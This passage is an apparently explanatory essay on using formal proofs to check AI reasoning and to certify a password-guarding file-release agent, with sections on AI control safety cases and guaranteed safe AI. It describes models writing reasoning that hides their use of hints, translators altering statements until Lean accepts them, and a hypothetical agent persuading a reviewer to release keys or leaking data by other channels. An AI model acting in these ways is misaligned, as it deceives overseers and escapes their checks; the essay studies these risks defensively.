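4. Otherwise, the language model proposes extra premises from the question, a source document or common sense. If Z3 finds that they are consistent with the accepted formulas and that the step now follows, the system accepts the premises and the step. If not, it reports the step as ungrounded.

The consistency tests protect the system from explosion. A second language model can also judge whether the premises are acceptable.

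A formula can easily be weaker than the thought it translates. In the paper's example, Charlie was born in 2005, and the reasoning includes the step "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023". This follows once the model supplies the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the year of birth. If the step were "at most 15" instead, Z3 would find it unsupported, not contradictory as Feng and colleagues write, because the premise sets only an upper limit and an age of 10 satisfies both formulas. The language model would then look for more premises.

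Feng and colleagues tested the system with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on logic puzzles (ProofWriter), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and tax law (SARA). The model could also revise reasoning that failed the check.

| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains in which every step passed | 45.2% | 25.3% | 15.2% |
| Right answers among chains that passed | 94.1% | 84.3% | 87.0% |
| Right answers among all chains | 75.8% | 81.4% | 80.0% |
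| Chains that passed after revision | 60.1% | 33.4% | 25.2% |
| Right answers among all chains after revision | 74.1% | 82.0% | 81.4% |

On ProofWriter the check is informative, because by these figures only about 61% of the chains that failed had the right answer. On BioASQ, about 80% of the failing chains had the right answer, almost the same share as among those that passed. Revision let many more chains pass but changed accuracy by less than two points, so it mostly improved how the model justified its answers. Ungrounded steps were the most common failure, and revision hardly changed the rate of untranslatable steps.

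When Feng and colleagues turned off premise generation, the pass rates fell to 3.3%, 2.9% and 0.6%. Nearly every success therefore depends on premises that a language model supplied to make a step follow. If a premise just repeats the step, Z3 will pass the step whether or not it is true, so the premise itself has to be checked. The judging model approved 87–96% of the premises attributed to the source text and 84–93% of those from common sense. *Position* (2026) points out that a learned judge offers only probabilistic soundness, unlike a sound checker such as Lean or Z3. VeriCoT relies on both a learned judge and Z3, so its guarantee is no stronger than the judge's. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that it can't guarantee that either the premises or the original reasoning is correct.

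A newer system checks each step while the model is still reasoning. If a step fails, the model receives the solver's report and rewrites the step before continuing. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LogicTrack*, tested this with seven models on eight benchmarks, including ProofWriter and SARA. Giving each benchmark equal weight, the results for the three proprietary models were:

| Model | Accuracy without the check | Accuracy with it | Unverified steps without the check | Unverified steps with it |
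|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 74.7% | 81.0% | 36.9% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 70.0% | 71.3% | 37.9% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81.7% | 82.3% | 64.5% | 51.2% |

Gemini 2.5, the most accurate of the three, gained about half a point, and more than half its steps still failed the check. On tax law, its share of unverified steps rose from 55% to 68%. The general fall in unverified steps is partly due to the system's design, which repeatedly regenerates any step that fails. LogicTrack also relies on a language model to judge the premises.

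### Translators that correct mistakes

These systems all depend on autoformalisation, the translation of ordinary language into a formal one by AI. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, treat each reasoning step as a sequent. A faithful translator should turn a valid step into a true sequent and an invalid step into a false one. They distinguish these failures:

- Error induction turns a valid step into a false sequent.
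- Silent correction turns an invalid step into a true sequent.
- Semantic drift keeps the truth value but loses the meaning. For instance, a translator could write 0 = 0 for every valid step and 0 = 1 for every invalid one.

To measure the first two, Cornish and colleagues took 12,784 steps from mathematical solutions that human experts had found free of errors. A language model subtly altered each step to make it invalid, and a panel of three models rated 97.8% of the alterations as successful. Eight systems translated both versions of each step into Lean, and a proving program tried to prove or refute the translations. If the program proves the translation of an altered step, the translating system has silently corrected the error, so the test needs no human-written translation for comparison.

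The four specialised translators all had high rates of silent correction. Goedel, the best of them at preserving valid steps, also corrected the most errors on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues think this is a side effect of training models to write Lean code that compiles and has a proof. The other four systems were general-purpose models (Qwen Plus, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7), and they made far fewer silent corrections. A translator that repairs mistakes may be welcome to someone who wants to prove theorems, but it is useless for finding errors in a model's reasoning.

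A "corrected" step need not be sensible. One altered problem contained the equation 3^x = 5, which has a real solution but no natural-number solution. The translator Kimina declared x to be a natural number, although it had correctly made x a real number in the unaltered problem. This made the assumptions contradictory, so they implied the wrong conclusion by the principle of explosion. Lecture notes from VIASM (2026) give a simpler case, in which "every prime greater than 2 is odd" becomes "every prime equal to 4 is odd". Lean accepts a proof of this because no prime equals 4.

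*Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) combines several checks to catch translation errors. One language model compares the Lean statement with the original. Another is given only the Lean code, without comments, and translates it back into English. The paper also uses numerical tests and a check for vacuous statements. Any substantive mismatch blocks automatic acceptance, because no single check establishes that a translation is faithful.

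An informal statement sometimes has no single correct translation. Ma (2026), in *Natural-Language Mathematical Statements to Formal Statements*, lists six formal objects that an integral sign can stand for. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) tests medical-device software requirements for ambiguity by translating the same requirement several times. Disagreement between the translations reveals an ambiguity that someone should resolve.

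### A theorem about faithful translation

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) prove that one kind of perfect translator cannot exist. They imagine a textbook that gives a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients and defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers. The book then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and includes the equation (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

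The remark is trivial if r exists, but r exists only if some n meets the condition. Let p be x₁ + x₂ − n. Then x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 solve the equation for every n, so no n meets the condition and r does not exist. Lean still accepts a careless translation, because its function for finding the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. So n becomes 0, r becomes 1 and the identity holds.

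Bastounis and colleagues think a faithful translator should refuse this text, so it must determine whether n exists. They prove that if k is at least 9, no program can do this for every polynomial, even with access to a solution of the halting problem (deciding whether a given program ever stops). The difficulty comes from the form of the question, "is there an n such that no x₁, …, xₖ solve the equation?" Adding further alternations of "there is" and "for all" to the definition of n makes the problem harder, without any finite limit. They call faithful translation "harder than any computational problem".

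The theorem applies to a translator that must either translate or refuse every text and must never be wrong. It does not apply to a translator that may also return "I don't know", or to one that writes the hidden assumption into the formula, as in "such an n exists, and the identity holds". If n does not exist, that formula is false, which is the result Cornish and colleagues want for an invalid step. The prover then has to establish whether n exists, and it does no harm if it fails to find a proof. In practice, the habit of accepting any translation that compiles is probably a greater danger than the theorem, and Bastounis and colleagues criticise that habit too.

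### The Navier–Stokes formalisation

Their main example is OpenAI's proof, announced on September 8, 2026, that smooth solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. The blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) drew attention to the Lean proof that OpenAI released alongside the readable one. According to OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the code proves that for every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and forces for which no smooth solution lasts for all time.

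Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes its theorem. They compared the steps of the readable proof with the code and found two that differ:

- A lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of one function up to order m by those of another up to order m + 4. The Lean version needs order m + 5, so it proves less.
- The paper's bound on the effect of pressure depends on one measure of the difference between two solutions. Lean's bound also depends on how steeply that difference varies in space, and the code reaches it by another argument.

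They claim only that the Lean code does not confirm the paper's versions, not that those versions are wrong. OpenAI does not appear to have replied.

Bastounis and colleagues explain that such differences can arise because an AI system revises its code until Lean accepts it, and nothing in that process rewards it for keeping the paper's argument. In a small experiment, they asked ChatGPT to translate a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. The proof used the wrong factors, (x − 1)(x + 1)². ChatGPT returned a correct Lean proof with the right ones, (x − 1)²(x + 1). This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but an overseer who uses Lean to check the original reasoning would wrongly pass it.

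Large projects can go wrong in the same way. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean, with other AI models doing most of the checking for faithfulness. Meta's paper reported that its system had formalised 56% of the target statements in one book. Jack McCarthy looked through them and found none without a fatal error.

### Matching the statement to the intention

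On the Xena blog, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who works with Lean, lists questions to ask before accepting that a theorem "was checked in Lean". He first asks whether the Lean statement matches the informal one, and then whether the code compiles. The Lean community's certificate for the Riemann proof also covered whether the code proves that exact statement and whether independent checkers accept it. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes code could pass all these tests and still follow a different argument from the readable proof, because the tests concern the theorem and not the argument for it.

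Comparing a formal statement with the informal one can take a lot of work. Buzzard mentions a Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, whose statement alone relies on more than 10,000 lines of definitions outside mathlib. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the exceptional groups on the list. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. If the list left out a group by mistake, the theorem would normally be false and have no proof. But the proof would not rule out a mistaken definition that made the theorem too weak.

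Compiling a formal proof can also be difficult. Buzzard's machine ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

No proof can provide evidence that a policy is worded correctly, because any policy can be a legitimate choice. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, found that administrators often struggle to verify that a policy permits exactly what they intend. Asking a language model to write the policy doesn't solve this, because someone still has to verify the result. The paper's tool computes which requests a policy allows and describes them in a readable form. In a user study of people reviewing policy changes, it raised accuracy on the hardest task from 39% to 93%. In the file store, a reviewer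 would probably find it easier to spot "keys" on a list of files that the agent may release than to spot a mistaken axiom.

### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

Even a perfect translation of a model's reasoning covers only what the model wrote. Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects the computation that led to the answer. One common test adds a hint to a question, such as that an expert favours answer C. If the model then switches to C, the hint probably influenced it, and faithful reasoning should mention the hint.

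*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports results from several such studies. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models revealed their use of hints in only 1–20% of cases. Another study tested 12 open-weight models with 7 to 685 billion parameters and measured faithfulness between 39.7% and 89.9%. A model's training method predicted its score better than its size did. The two studies used different models and measures, so their percentages are not directly comparable, but both found a good deal of unfaithful reasoning.

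Other experiments change the reasoning itself. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes tests that cut the reasoning short, paraphrase it, insert mistakes or make the model unlearn a step. If making a step wrong doesn't change the answer, the model probably did not depend on that step. One study found that corrupting a step no longer affected the answer past a point 70–85% of the way through the reasoning.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less faithful to how it reached its answer. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a study in which reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers reduced faithfulness by 10–14 points without reducing accuracy. Feng and colleagues and Hu and colleagues also trained models on reasoning that had passed their solvers' checks. Such training rewards valid steps as well as right answers, but a model could still take its answer from a hint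 and then write a valid derivation of it, which a solver would accept.

Perrier calls a typed program a certificate of "computational faithfulness", but the evidence for this comes only from comparing the program with the model's written reasoning. The two matched fully in 43% of cases and partly in another 38%. Perrier concedes that such matches do not show that the written reasoning determines what the model does.

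A valid derivation from true premises justifies releasing the minutes, however the model arrived at it. But faithfulness matters when an overseer reads the reasoning to predict what the model will do next or to find out whether it has a hidden aim. *LEANGUARD* (2026) addresses only the easier task of checking whether each tool call an agent proposes is permissible, given a policy that people have reviewed, a trusted record of the current state and the history of earlier calls. Its guarantees depend on that policy and record being right, but not on the agent's account of its reasons.

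## Writing and judging a safety claim that rests on a consistency proof

A company can certify its file store without relying on the agent's explanation of its reasons, because the store acts only on derivations and signatures. The certificate below covers the version of the store with three principals. The operator's two rules accept approvals from the reviewer, the reviewer has approved only the minutes, and nobody has delegated anything to the model.

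### A certificate for the file-release agent

| Claim | Acceptable evidence | Remaining assumption | How failure would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The policy calculus is consistent | A cut-elimination proof that a proof assistant has checked | Elementary reasoning about finite derivations, and the proof assistant itself | The store accepts a derivation for a decoy file that nobody would approve |
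| 2. "Operator says release(keys)" has no derivation | Non-interference for the model's statements, and a case analysis of the other statements | The certificate lists everything that the operator and reviewer have signed | The log contains a correct derivation for the keys, with the statements that allowed it |
| 3. The checker accepts only correct derivations | A proof about the checker's code, as for con-leche, and a second checker with separate code | The compiler, runtime and hardware work as expected | The two checkers disagree about a logged derivation |
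| 4. The formulas mean what the company intended | People inspect the list of files that the policy can release and try sample requests | The owner and the reviewer mean the same thing by "approved" | An owner objects to a release that passed every check |
| 5. The agent behaves well | Adversarial tests, and monitoring of everything else the agent can do | The agent behaves in use as it did in the tests | Passwords turn up outside the company, but the log shows no release |

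The second claim implies the first, but listing them separately is useful because they stay valid for different lengths of time. Cut elimination is a theorem about the calculus, so it remains true when the policy changes. The case analysis holds for only one policy, so someone must repeat it whenever the operator or the reviewer signs something new.

The decoy catches accidents and careless attacks, but an agent that had found a real contradiction could request the keys and leave the decoy alone. The log would reveal this only after the store had released the keys. To guard against this, the company can have the store refuse any correct derivation for the keys and alert a person. If the second claim is true, no such derivation will ever arrive, so the refusal won't inconvenience anyone with a legitimate request.

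Testing is still worthwhile after a proof because it can expose a false assumption. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, published on kirancodes.me, describes testing a verified implementation of the compression library zlib by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many unusual inputs. The fuzzing revealed a buffer overflow, a fault in which a program writes beyond the memory set aside for it. The overflow was in Lean's runtime, which the verified program relied on.

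### The strongest claim and a tempting one

The case analysis for the keys used nothing about that file except that the reviewer had not approved it, so it applies to every file other than the minutes. The strongest claim that the evidence supports is therefore:

"Under policy version 12, nothing the model states can produce a derivation that releases any file except the minutes. The release program opens a file only when checker version 3 accepts a derivation that releases it, and this checker accepts only derivations that follow the rules of the calculus. The release program will therefore open no other file, provided that the proof assistant checked these proofs correctly, the compiler, runtime and hardware work as expected, nobody steals a signing key, and the operator and reviewer sign nothing further."

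Even if every condition above holds, the evidence does not support the claim "Formal verification guarantees that our AI agent cannot leak company passwords." The proofs cover the release program, and the agent may have other ways to send data. They also cover files, not their contents. If an employee has pasted a password into the minutes, the release program will release it with the file, and the strongest claim will still be true.

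The software engineer Alperen Keles wants people to stop speaking of "formally verified software" and to say each time which properties were verified, and of what object. Keles (2026) explains in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that readers used to assume a verified compiler or operating system had passed a meaningful test, because the work took so much effort that researchers staked their reputations on it. AI has made such proofs easy to produce, so a reader can no longer infer from the effort that the theorem is worth having.

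### No crashes in 123 libraries

Anthropic's proofs for 123 open-source libraries, published with the startup Theorem on October 22, 2026, are a large real example of narrow claims. They build on OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software, in which small test programs feed inputs to a library and report any crash.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes how Anthropic turned the expected outcome of each existing test into a formal property of the compiled test program. Claude then wrote proofs for 239 entry points, the places where a test enters a library, and the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq checked the proofs. The work took a few weeks.

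The property is that for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion. Fuzzing can try only a tiny part of this range, because the number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits. The proofs hold within a model of the computer, on these conditions:

- The program runs on a RISC-V processor.
- It has a single thread and includes all the library code it needs.
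- It has a fixed amount of memory.
- Linux responds to it as the model specifies.

A web browser that calls the same library from several threads on an ordinary laptop is outside the guarantee.

OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Where Claude had to change the code, the proved theorem applies only to the repaired version, so it doesn't protect anyone still running the old one. Anthropic is also publishing the specifications it could not prove. An assessor should want the same from any certificate, because a list of successes doesn't show which properties someone tried and failed to prove.

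A program that never crashes can still produce the wrong output. For example, a decompression program could return an empty file for every input. To rule this out, one has to specify the right output. This was possible for zlib because a public standard, RFC 1950, defines the format. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to this standard.

Keles points out that working on compiled code removes the compiler from the list of assumptions and allows one model of the processor to be used for programs in many languages. The models of the processor and of Linux remain on the list, and both need separate testing.

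A Google DeepMind project shows how much people may still have to read when a machine checks the proofs. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, used AI agents to prove security properties of Signal's messaging code, such as forward secrecy, which keeps old messages secret even if someone later steals a key. Lean's kernel checked about 6.5 million lines of proof. The proofs rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, and the kernel cannot check whether those are right. A careful reader covering 200 lines an hour would need 130 hours to read them. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the theorem covers a small program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of Signal's library.

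### From a program to an agent's conduct

Suppose someone wants a similar theorem for the agent: "For every conversation of up to 100,000 words, the agent never helps anyone steal a password." A language model with fixed weights is also a mathematical object, and it has a finite number of possible inputs, as the libraries did. The model's size makes proofs difficult, but they may become easier as AI gets better at finding them.

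The larger difficulty is defining "helps". A model of a processor defines exactly what a memory error is, but there is no comparable definition of which replies help a thief. An explanation of how the company resets passwords might help one reader steal an account and another recover their own. The two conversations could even be identical word for word, and then no property of the text could distinguish them.

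One can make the claim provable by replacing "helps" with a condition a program can test, such as that the agent's reply never contains any of 40 listed passwords. A filter that blocks replies containing a listed password would then be easy to verify. But the agent could spell a password backwards, or describe where to find it, without breaking the rule. Someone still has to judge how much of the original worry the formal condition covers, because the proof doesn't show this.

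The file store's certificate avoids this problem because its strongest claim is about the release program, which is small and has exact rules, rather than about what the agent says.

### Proposals to prove AI systems safe

Some researchers have hoped to prove far more than this. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that the only path to controllable general AI is to build systems that provably meet requirements set by people. Capable AI would find the proofs, and a small trusted program would check them. Hardware would run only software that came with a suitable proof. This extends Necula and Lee's idea from one operating system to the world's computers. Because it is hard to prove anything about neural networks, Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that AI could extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary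 code.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues published in 2024, turned this ambition into a general framework with three parts:

1. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect the world.
2. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
3. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

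For the file store, the world model would cover the release program, the network, the staff and anyone trying to break in. The specification might be that the chance of an outsider learning a password within a year is below one in 10,000. The verifier would have to prove that the agent's planned actions keep the chance below that limit. The certificate in the table has the same structure, but its world model is far smaller, consisting of a list of signed statements and the rules of a calculus. Its specification is that no derivation releases an unapproved file.

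Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to build the larger version. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed, began in 2024 with £59 million. In April 2025, the University of Oxford announced in *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* that nine teams would work on quantitative safety guarantees for AI in particular applications. The original plan also had a political aim. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis from May 2026, successful demonstrations were meant to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers".

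### What became of Safeguarded AI

The programme changed course because AI improved faster than its designers had expected. It had reserved £18 million for a team that would train AI models to do the formal work. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple explained that general-purpose models now seemed likely to acquire most of the abilities this work required anyway. ARIA cancelled the selection shortly before applications closed, when Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that it would choose no team. The money went to open-source tools for writing and checking formal models.

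ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the main application. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the programme had wanted to demonstrate a way of deploying AI that was much less risky than a general-purpose chat service. This assumed that developers might not make high-risk models openly available, which ARIA now considers disproved. Nora Ammann, who took over as director when Dalrymple became an adviser, writes in the new thesis that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices.

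The technical prediction that AI would make proofs easy to produce came true early, but the political prediction that developers might accept gatekeepers looks much weaker. Neither development tested the most ambitious part of the 2024 framework, a world model good enough to support guarantees about AI acting in the world at large. The first-round projects on physical systems are continuing, and Ammann still plans to move towards such systems as the tools mature. The team on one of these projects, which covers pharmaceutical supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry before modelling how it works, which gives some idea of how much work even a single domain takes.

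### Whether anyone can model enough of the world

Critics of guaranteed safe AI thought from the start that the world model would be the obstacle. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that proofs about AI in the physical world could at best cover rough approximations of its behaviour. A proof about a program can be exact because the program is a formal object, but a theorem about a person or a power station applies only to a simplified description of them.

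People are especially hard to describe in a world model. Suppose the agent tells the reviewer that an auditor urgently needs the keys, and the reviewer signs approved(keys). The derivation is then correct, and the release program opens the file. Every theorem in the certificate remains true, because even the strongest claim assumed that the reviewer would sign nothing further. Removing that assumption would require a world model that predicts which messages could persuade this reviewer, including messages from an agent that may be more persuasive than anyone who built the world model.

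In a related point about ordinary software, Keles compares a database to a car's engine, because engineers can state precisely what it should do. A user interface is more like the seat, for which there are guidelines and preferences but no formula. The closer software comes to its users, the less sense it makes to speak of proving all of it correct, and an AI agent that talks to people is about as close as software can get.

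Easily produced proofs can even hide the problem when the same model writes both the specification and the proof. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss an engineer at Anthropic who had Claude formalise a software toolkit, which led to 16 sets of fixes for real faults. They call this an excellent way to find bugs, but it did not establish that the toolkit was correct. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in stressing the expert's role. But Ammann also expects trust to become concentrated in specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs, and Ammann's thesis includes funding for tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. The 123-library project partly avoided this problem because its specifications came from existing fuzz tests.

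Proponents can reply that a guarantee can be worth having even if it doesn't cover the whole world. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people on board. The proofs removed whole classes of software fault, which the attackers could not reintroduce, and did so without a model of the attackers' psychology.

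The thesis also describes how to limit the damage when a world model is wrong. A main controller, which may be a neural network, runs a physical system such as part of a power grid. A monitor checks whether incoming measurements fit the model, and if they don't, a simpler backup controller takes over. The certificate covers the main controller, monitor and backup together. For the neural network itself, the thesis suggests certificates such as Lyapunov functions, which assign each state of a system a number that falls as the system runs. They work rather like the ordinals in Gentzen's proof, because a decreasing measure rules out the bad outcome. AI can search for such a function, and a small trusted program can check it.

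This reply is strong when a harmful action has to pass a checker first. An agent that can get the keys only from the release program must get past the checker, whatever its intentions. The reply is weak when the harm comes from what a message does to its reader, because no comparable checker stands between them. The critics are probably right that no proof will soon show a general-purpose agent to be safe. But that is an objection to the original ambition of guaranteed safe AI, and a company can accept it and still put a verified checker in front of its passwords.

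### The proof as one part of a safety case

Most of the evidence about an agent's conduct will therefore come from tests and monitoring, and a safety case can combine that evidence with proofs. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides one main claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence or a stated assumption.

Korbak, Clymer and colleagues (2025) published a suitable example, *A sketch of an AI control safety case*. The main claim is that a hypothetical AI agent, which works inside an AI company, will not smuggle out sensitive information. The argument doesn't assume that the agent is well-intentioned. A team of testers deliberately builds models that try to steal data in an imitation of the company's systems, while safeguards such as monitoring try to stop them. The case then depends on three further claims:

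- The testers brought out the model's full ability to steal data.
- The safeguards work at least as well in real use as in the test.
- The developers estimated the risk in real use cautiously from the test results.

In such a case, the proofs about the file store would support the smaller claim that the agent cannot obtain unapproved files through the release program. Non-interference holds for any model, so for that route nobody has to show that the testers brought out the model's full ability, or extrapolate from sampled attacks to future ones.

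The claim about real use still needs evidence. Ammann's thesis notes that someone who receives a proof must have good reason to believe that it concerns the system in front of them. The company would have to use configuration records and inspections to show that the running checker is the version in the proof, that the policy is version 12, and that no other program can open the files. For other routes, such as e-mail or a persuaded reviewer, the case would rely on adversarial tests and on measures such as requiring a second person to confirm approvals.

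Rough numbers can help an assessor decide which evidence to improve. Suppose the assessor estimates the yearly chance of a leak from each cause as one in a million for an inconsistency in the calculus, one in 10,000 for a fault in the checker, one in 100 for a mistaken approval and one in 50 for some other channel. The total chance is at most the sum of these, about 3%, even if the failures are related. A better consistency proof could lower this by at most 0.0001 percentage points. Requiring a second reviewer might halve the risk of a mistaken approval, which would lower the total by half a percentage point.

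The numbers are invented, but the ranking is probably realistic for a calculus this simple. For a new and complicated logic with no proof of cut elimination, an inconsistency could be the largest item on the list.

Some changes to the system weaken the case without affecting any proof. If the company gives the agent an e-mail account, the agent has a new way to send out anything it can already read. The company must repeat the adversarial tests before relying on the main claim again.
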